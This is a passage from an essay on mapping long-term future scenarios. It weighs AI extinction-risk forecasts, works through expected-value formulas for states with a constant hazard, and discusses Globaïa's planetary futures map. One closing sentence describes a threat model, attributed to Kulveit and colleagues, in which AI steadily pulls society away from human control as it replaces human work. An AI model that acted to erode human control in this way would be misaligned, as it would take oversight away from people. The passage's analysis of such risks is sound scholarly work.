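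A full dynamic map would also need transition probabilities, which nobody has. With 34 scenarios, there are 34 × 33, or 1,122, possible moves between them, even if the probabilities never change. Estimates for a single exit already vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Globaïa cites, superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. If the yearly risk stayed constant, these would be about 0.5% and 4% per century. A state worth 4 per century that faced only this hazard would have an expected total of about 790 on the first estimate, which is higher than Z's, and 100 on the second, which only matches X's. Globaïa also cites a figure of 10% from a survey of AI researchers, but it can't be converted to a rate per century because the survey set no date.

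Critics can reply that leaving out the arrows is also an assumption. This reply works against anyone who uses the map to choose a long-term goal, but not against someone who uses it only to discuss values, because showing only positions doesn't imply that every state is permanent. If a state has value w per period and a constant chance q of ending each period, and everything after it has expected value V, then its expected undiscounted total is w/q + V. Ranking states by w alone is guaranteed to give the right order only if q and V are the same for all of them. Someone who picks the highest dot is therefore assuming something about how long states last and what follows them, even if they don't mean to.

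Made-up probabilities would not be much better, since their apparent precision might lead readers to trust them too much. A middle course is to mark only which way each state tends to drift and whether people could reverse each exit. Globaïa's map of planetary futures does something similar without giving odds. Besides attractors, it marks refuges where nature recovers, chasms for existential risk, and deserts for difficult ground that people must cross. Z's first five centuries would count as a desert.

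These marks can support some firm conclusions without exact numbers. If the only irreversible exit leads somewhere bad, and the chance of taking it never falls below some fixed level above zero, people will eventually end up there. One state is better than another if it has higher wellbeing and a lower hazard, and both lead to equally good futures.

But the marks wouldn't distinguish X from Y, because both have one irreversible exit to zero. The map would also need at least a rough duration for each, such as a thousand years for X and ten thousand for Y. A mapmaker who couldn't estimate those durations would have to leave X and Y unranked.

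People will also disagree about some of the arrows. Kulveit and colleagues would draw a steady drift away from human control as AI replaces human work, while Jedlička would expect revolts to send different countries in different directions. The mapmaker could draw both and label each with the assumption behind it.
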